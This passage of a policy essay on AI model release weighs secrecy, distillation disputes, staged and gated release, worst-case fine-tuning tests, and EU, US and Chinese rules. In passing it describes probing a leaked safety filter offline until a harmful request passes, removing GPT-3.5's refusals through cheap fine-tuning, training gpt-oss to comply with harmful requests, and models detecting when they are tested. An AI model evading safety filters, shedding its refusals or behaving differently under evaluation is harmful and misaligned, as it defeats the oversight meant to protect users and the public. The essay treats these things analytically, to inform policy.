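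But an attacker now has both R1's weights and the filter's instructions. He could test requests on his own hardware, where nobody can ban him, until one gets a harmful answer past the filter, and then use it on a service with the same protection. Nobody has published evidence on how often this happens, and DeepSeek may have changed the instructions since.

An earlier case gives some evidence that a public detector can help people evade it. In 2019 a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and a program to detect such text. Shevlane and Dafoe report that when the team discarded the articles the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the team first trained the detector on many of them. A propagandist with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way.

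Cryptographers have long held that a cipher should be secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Some AI safety methods come close to this standard. If a developer removes virology from a model's training data, publishing that fact doesn't restore the missing knowledge. A detector falls short because publishing its full design would reveal its weak points. Its developer can still publish the general method so that others can build their own detectors, while keeping the trained detector and its thresholds private.

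### Distillation

A company can keep its design completely secret and still lose much of what the design achieved, through distillation. Another developer sends the company's model (the teacher) a large number of prompts $q$, stores the answers $c$, and trains its own model (the student) to make those answers more probable:

$$L(w) = -\sum_{(q,c)} \log p_w(c \mid q)$$

Distillation is ordinary supervised fine-tuning of one model, the student, on examples written by another, the teacher. It worked for the projects that copied R1, and developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The teacher can also create training tasks or grade the student's work. Distillation requires access to the teacher, and it tells the student's developer nothing directly about the teacher's architecture or training.

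Some distillation happens by accident. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they deny including such text on purpose in the last phase of pretraining.

### The dispute of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would make good training material. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

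In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses from Claude, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. On September 8 three US agencies named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of how those companies develop models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). On September 30 OpenAI also accused Moonshot, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

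The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations, TechRadar reported. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former research head at the AI company SenseTime. Tian calls distillation common practice and sees the accusations as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic and the industry letter also describe the technique itself as normal; the objection is to obtaining the answers by fraud or other unlawful means.

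Large-scale copying probably took place, since two competing American companies and several government agencies report it, although the accusers have a commercial or national interest and outsiders cannot inspect the logs. How much the copying contributed is far less clear, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure this. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to the contribution. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are few compared with MiniMax's 13 million, yet OpenThoughts needed only 114,000 examples to bring a Qwen model close to DeepSeek's own result.

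Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that ByteDance's founder forbade distilling rivals' models and accepted that progress would be slower as a result. This suggests that the company considered the technique valuable, but not how valuable. In the reply that Anthropic published in July, Amodei says that distillation can bring Chinese laboratories to within a few months of American ones but not level with them.

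Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. Whether they do depends on which of the teacher's answers the developer trains on. R1's political refusals passed to the Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, but a developer who doesn't want refusals can leave them out of the training data.

Distillation reduces the value of keeping a design secret once the model is on sale. To stop others from copying a public model's abilities, a company has to control access to the model's answers, for example by checking customers' identities or hiding the model's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest users to examine how the model reached an answer. Even under strict controls, a developer can buy conversations that other people have had with the model, as Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities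 over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Secrecy is most useful for models that a laboratory uses only internally, since outsiders have no answers to copy.

### Which designs to withhold

The three premises hold to very different degrees for different kinds of design.

| Kind of design | Who could do harm with it | Case for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe for a specific dangerous ability, such as designing pathogens | Anyone with suitable open weights and a modest budget | Strong |
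| Working details of a safeguard in use, such as a detector's thresholds | People trying to get past it | Strong while the safeguard is in use |
| Training method well ahead of anything public | Rival laboratories and governments | Moderate |
| Questions and answers of a safety test | Developers who want to look safe | Moderate for the questions, weak for the method |
| General training method that others are close to finding | Many people, but they would soon have it anyway | Weak |
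| Safety technique that still works when everyone knows it | Hardly anyone | Very weak |

When a recipe for a dangerous ability is published, all three premises hold best in biology, where defences take years to develop. The third premise is less certain for hacking, because defenders can use the same recipe to find and repair flaws.

The case for keeping an advanced training method secret rests on Bostrom's race argument, so it holds only to the extent that the leading laboratory spends its extra time on safety. If the laboratory instead releases each model as fast as it can, secrecy mainly protects its income.

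Test questions are a special case because publishing them can ruin the test if models are then trained on them. DeepSeek removed about six million texts from its mathematics data alone because they shared ten consecutive words with test questions or solutions, and it admits that this filter misses paraphrases. A developer can avoid the problem by publishing how a test works, a few sample questions and the results, while keeping the rest of the questions private.

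## Choosing how far to open a model: tests, stages and law

A developer that keeps its test questions private can still publish the model, and it can choose when, to whom and on what terms. Companies have tried several of the many possible arrangements between a free download on the first day and permanent secrecy, and governments have begun to write rules about which ones they will accept.

### Forms of release between open and closed

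OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known example of a staged release. The company trained the model in four sizes and published them from smallest to largest, with 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between stages, it looked for signs of misuse and let partner universities study the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found fake news articles generated by GPT-2. The largest version scored 6.9 out of 10 and the next largest 6.7, so publishing the last one seemed unlikely to change much. OpenAI also reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

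Staged release helps only if experience with one model is a good guide to the next. That was roughly true of the four sizes of GPT-2, but is less so now. Kimi K3.1 Pro was far better at building exploits than Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released three months earlier. Even if K3 had caused few incidents in those three months, that would have been poor evidence about K3.1 Pro.

In April 2026, Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview by type of user instead of by model size. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations that would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software and in other widely used software. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and about 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic could monitor their use and cut off anyone who misused the model. The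 partners' fixes also help people who never used Mythos. But Anthropic alone decided who qualified, and those left out, such as a small hospital or a foreign university, could neither use the model nor check Anthropic's claims about it.

Two months later the US government asked OpenAI for a similar arrangement. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 publicly on June 26, but at the government's request it first released the model only to a small group of "trusted partners" and told officials who they were, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. By July 8 the administration had approved a broad launch. The think tank, which opposes the administration, warns that officials could let one political party use an advanced model before an election and keep it from the other. Nobody has reported such a case, but no public rules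 existed to prevent one.

Hosted fine-tuning, in which the provider keeps the weights, gives only limited protection against misuse. In 2023 researchers at Princeton and elsewhere used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten harmful examples, for under 20 cents. Providers can screen for such obvious examples, but other researchers have since hidden harmful training in text that looks harmless.

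A developer can also give researchers deeper access than customers get. If it sends them the weights, one careless recipient can leak the model, as happened with the first LLaMA. The secure interfaces that Casper and colleagues describe avoid this, but let researchers do only what the developer's system supports.

Finally, a developer can announce a model and publish the weights later, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. How much a delay helps depends on how fast people repair their software. Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every $h$ days. After a delay of $d$ days, the share still open is

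$$2^{-d/h}$$

If $h$ is 30 days, 72% of the flaws are still open after two weeks and 3% after 150 days. If $h$ is a year, as it might be for hospital equipment, 75% are still open even after 150 days. Z.ai's two-week delay was therefore too short to protect most users of ordinary software.

| Form of release | Customisation | Reflectiveness | Oversight of users | Oversight of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
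| Staged by size | Full, for the sizes already public | Outsiders can study the smaller versions | None over public versions, but time to look for misuse | Good for the smaller versions |
| Vetted users first | Little, and only for those users | Little for the public | Strong | Weak, unless the users may publish criticism |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Wide, until the provider withdraws it | Outsiders can test behaviour but not its causes | Fairly strong | Weak |
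| Secure researcher access | None for the public | Good, if researchers may publish | Strong | Good, if the developer does not pick the researchers |
| Delayed weights | Full after the delay | Outsiders can study the weights after the delay | Strong at first, then none | Strong after the delay |

None of these arrangements preserves every benefit. Releasing the weights after a delay comes closest to satisfying supporters of openness, while the nearest fit for people worried about misuse is an ordinary hosted service combined with secure access for researchers.

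### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer that wants to publish weights has to know what other people could turn the model into. Most safety tests examine the model as its developer trained it, with its refusals in place. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI instead used what they called malicious fine-tuning:

1. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests until it stopped refusing.
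2. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it further on tasks related to creating biological threats.
3. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

OpenAI researchers then compared the altered model with o3 to see whether gpt-oss could become dangerous in absolute terms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, assigns a "High" level to models that could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI had rated o3 below High in both biology and hacking, and the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3. The comparison with other open models measured marginal risk, and it suggested that the release might add a little risk in biology and no substantial risk in hacking. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

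The comparison with open models was strict, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model. Similar training might have raised the other models' scores and reduced the difference. The test was incomplete, however, because it measured only what one team could achieve with the methods of mid-2025, and attackers have had more than a year since then to find better ones. OpenAI asked outside experts to comment on the method but made the decision to release the model itself.

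The main objection to comparing a new model with existing ones is that the baseline rises with every release, so the least careful company sets the standard for everyone else. A developer that used GLM-5.3 as the baseline, for example, could publish a model as good at building exploits as Mythos Preview and truthfully say that it had added little to what was already available.

OpenAI's High level does not move in this way, although the company could rewrite it. Using both standards would be better than using either alone. A developer could then cite existing open models to justify a release only if the new model also stayed below a fixed ceiling. Withholding a model is pointless if an equal one is already public, as supporters of openness can argue, but a new model with the same skills may be much cheaper to run. A fair comparison therefore has to include running costs as well as test scores.

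### Matching the form of release to the evidence

The proposal in *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, would have public bodies set such a ceiling. It has no numbered tiers, but it describes different treatment for models with different risks:

- Most models stay open to everyone.
- If a model exceeds a risk threshold but would clearly benefit science, credentialed researchers may download it, much as they apply for genetic data from UK Biobank. Others may work with it in a "sandbox", a controlled system that never hands over the weights.
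- If no form of open release is safe, the developer keeps the weights.

To place a model in one of these groups, a developer would need something like a safety case, a method that Britain's AISI has been developing. A safety case consists of a precise claim, evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. For example, the claim might be that the model would not enable a biology graduate to produce a particular toxin. A low score on a biology test would be evidence, but the developer would also have to explain why fine-tuning could not raise the score. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss would supply much of what such a case needs.

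Government safety institutes would set the thresholds and publish their testing methods. Specialists in fields such as chemical weapons would help them, and security agencies could contribute classified information. One template in the proposal is the scientific board that advises the international body responsible for banning chemical weapons.

Özcan and colleagues illustrate the lack of a common standard with two models from May 2025. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because the model might help people make weapons. DeepSeek published an updated R1 with few restrictions, though it scored higher on general benchmarks. These benchmarks do not measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but no one was required to check before its release.

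Even experts would find it hard to agree on a threshold. The proposal describes two reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from the think tank RAND. Both concluded that making such weapons still took considerable expertise, but RAND was much more alarmed. This was partly because RAND looked at general language models, while the Academies looked mainly at specialised design tools. The proposal gives no numerical threshold that would settle such a difference.

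The comparison with UK Biobank also has limits. If a researcher leaks some genetic data, UK Biobank can still control access to the rest, but one leak of a model's weights ends the restriction permanently. A sandbox is therefore much safer than a vetted download for the most dangerous models. The scheme also depends on developers accepting the verdict. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, which shows that they can gather evidence in time, but they had no power to stop Moonshot from publishing.

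### The European exemption and its limits

The European Union has the most developed law on this. Since August 2025, its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

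Developers of open-source models are exempt from the duties to document their models and to give information about them to other businesses. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, under a licence that lets people use, modify and share the model freely. It does not have to publish the training data, so the Act's definition of open source is looser than the OSI's. But according to the European Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it requires large users to obtain a separate commercial licence. The Llama 3.1 and Kimi K3 licences have such clauses and would probably not qualify, while GLM-5.3's MIT licence would qualify. Exempt developers must still follow the copyright rules and publish a summary of their training data, which gives outsiders at least a rough idea of what shaped the model.

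The exemption ends for models with "systemic risk". Their developers must test them, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether it is open or closed. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights that take part in processing each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens.

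| Model | $N$ | $D$ | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | about 6 trillion | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ |
| DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ |

Llama 3.1 is well above the threshold and R1's base model is below it, although R1 was much better at mathematics and programming. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 104 billion active weights and would cross the threshold after training on 16 trillion tokens. That is an ordinary amount for a leading model, so the stricter duties probably apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro in Europe.

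The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and banned apps that make fake nude images (National Law Review, July 2026). Neither change affects the open-source exemption or the point at which it ends.

The law is weakest after a model is published. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but an order to Moonshot would not delete copies of Kimi that people have already downloaded. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the Act, accounts for this. As *Beyond the Binary* explains, it calls on open-weight developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

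### American policy: closed models first

US policy has favoured open weights in principle. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued export rules for the weights of some advanced closed models but excluded published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rules in May. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 let developers decide whether to release weights and encouraged open American models, partly so that other countries would build on them rather than Chinese ones.

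After Mythos Preview, the Trump administration became more interested in testing models before release. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would show advanced models to the government early. The order imposed no licensing or preclearance, according to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress argues that after such a threat, companies can no longer treat officials' requests as optional, and that the United States now effectively licenses advanced models.

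The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. It provides for a 30-day government review before release, during which the company keeps the model in a secure environment and logs who uses it. Sources told Axios that open models are excluded (*Scoop*, 2026), and nothing in the framework restricts them after release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told industry executives they were considering extending it to open-weight models. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered.

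This arrangement puts the strictest review on models that a company could withdraw the next day, while exempting open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. A practical explanation is that the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and a voluntary scheme works on companies that want the US government's "good graces", as a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But the exemption also covers American developers such as Amazon and Nvidia, which do want the government's favour.

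US officials have treated Chinese models as a separate problem. In July 2026, after Kimi K3's launch, they considered issuing security warnings and limiting government purchases (*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, 2026). The Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. By mid-October the government had taken no such step in response to the accusations of distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

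In November the Treasury and a White House office discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The rule would apply to Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. The aim was to discourage the use of Chinese models without a new restriction that might anger industry or Beijing. Such a rule could also help reflectiveness, because customers would learn whose model was answering them. It would help more if it covered every model, since people may also want to know when an American company's values shape the answers they get.

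### China's rules

China's main regulation on generative AI, from 2023, applies to both open and closed models. *Beyond the Binary* describes it as focused more on controlling content and protecting users' rights than on testing for dangerous abilities.

The export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026 would regulate release more directly. According to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure. An industry researcher quoted there says the draft would prohibit exports of "core" large models and restrict "important" ones. Depending on how officials define those words, the rules could affect almost no commercial models or all the leading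 ones.

A new open-source release would get a licence automatically. On October 22 an account affiliated with state television reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration looks like a formality for now, but once developers have to register every open release, the government can refuse one without a new law. Beijing could justify a refusal by citing the draft's concern about malicious code, which Western safety researchers share.

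### What a ban could achieve

A government can forbid its agencies to buy an open model, forbid companies to use it, or forbid anyone to host or download it. Copies that already exist complicate each of these rules. GLM-5.3's weights take up 320 gigabytes, which fit on a pocket-sized drive and can be downloaded in about 43 minutes over a one-gigabit home connection. Altered copies are even harder to control. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reported that Hugging Face had more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen in March 2026.

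A ban would do little to stop criminals. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China cite a series of breaches at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A rule about software will not deter someone who is already breaking into banks. If American hosting companies and Hugging Face removed the model, unskilled attackers might find it harder to get, but they could turn to foreign hosts or to copies that others share.

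A ban would do more to reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese developers, because companies mostly obey the law. The two committees compare Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment, which rural carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it, so on this argument it is cheaper to act early. The committees think models may be harder to remove than equipment, because a business can adapt a model, rename it and pass it on inside another product without disclosing its origin. That also makes any ban or disclosure rule difficult to follow, because a company may not know which models its suppliers have used.

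A broad ban would also harm safety, because American scientists and security teams would lose some of the best models they can inspect and run privately, such as Qwen and GLM, while users elsewhere kept them. A rule covering only federal agencies and critical infrastructure would avoid most of this harm and still address the worst cases of dependence.

### Export controls

Export controls could in principle prevent an American developer from publishing a dangerous model, because putting weights on the internet makes them available in every country. Present US rules generally do not cover software that is already public. If the government changed this, developers would have to check who each user was, which would destroy "the core of open access", according to Just Security. According to the same article, such controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. They would also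 leave Chinese developers free to publish.

The Entity List is also poorly suited to stopping downloads. Z.ai has been on it since January 2025, so American companies need a licence to send the company controlled technology, but downloading GLM-5.3 does not involve sending the company anything.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the obvious candidate, since training a new model takes thousands of chips. In November 2026 the Trump administration issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Such rules may slow future Chinese models, but they have no effect on existing weights,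 which can be copied onto a hard drive. According to another article in Just Security, export controls are likely to buy time without determining who leads in AI. Buying time still has some value to defenders.

Any American limit on publication may also face a constitutional challenge. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that an encryption program's source code was protected speech, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. That reasoning fits weights less well, since nobody writes them or can read them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. A published design, such as a paper on a training method, has a much stronger claim to protection than weights.

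### Mandatory testing for open and closed models alike

Because nobody can recall weights, the most useful time to intervene is before a developer publishes them. This is the main reason to require tests, as Amodei proposed in his reply to the industry letter. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Some future models could help people to cause severe harm.
2. Tests before release can identify most of these models.
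3. Developers will not all run such tests, or act on the results, unless they have to.
4. Governments can enforce a requirement on the developers that matter.

The 2026 hacking results support the first premise, and Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 without a published safety framework supports the third. The premises about tests and enforcement are more doubtful.

Even if a test includes malicious fine-tuning, a pass would give limited assurance, because testers cannot anticipate every later modification and some models can detect when they are being tested. A clear failure would be more informative, because it would show that at least one team could make the model dangerous.

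Enforcement is hardest across borders. No American or European law can make a Chinese laboratory submit a model for testing before it publishes the weights in China. But a government can require test results from companies that host the model or sell it to businesses in its territory, and the Chinese developer Moonshot wants income from those companies. The EU already applies its duties to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. Such rules give commercial developers a reason to test their models, but they give no reason to a developer that publishes weights without seeking customers abroad.

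Some supporters of openness suspect that holding open and closed models to the same tests would in effect ban open weights above a certain level of ability. A closed model with dangerous skills might pass because its provider filters requests and checks customers' identities, while an open model with the same skills would fail because users can remove its safeguards. The supporters are right about the effect, but the rule isn't unfair if the difference in risk is real. To be consistent, regulators would also have to count the dangers of closed models, including theft of the weights and accidents like OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face.

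Cost is a better objection. OpenAI and Google can easily pay for months of expert testing, but Ai2 or the Swiss universities behind Apertus might have to give up a release. Ai2 and the Swiss universities also publish the data that outsiders most need to examine a model's values. Regulators could avoid losing these releases by exempting models that are clearly weaker than ones already tested, and by having public institutes test free models at public expense. CAISI and AISI already do much of this work.

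A government could also use mandatory testing to censor models. The Center for American Progress fears that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of approval. It wants Congress to write public rules for advanced models and to require that any order restricting a model, including an open-weight model, be disclosed and open to court review. Limiting mandatory tests to specific dangers such as biological weapons and hacking would reduce the opportunity for abuse. Publishing the results, except for details that would help an attacker, would also reduce it by letting outsiders see why one model passed and another failed.
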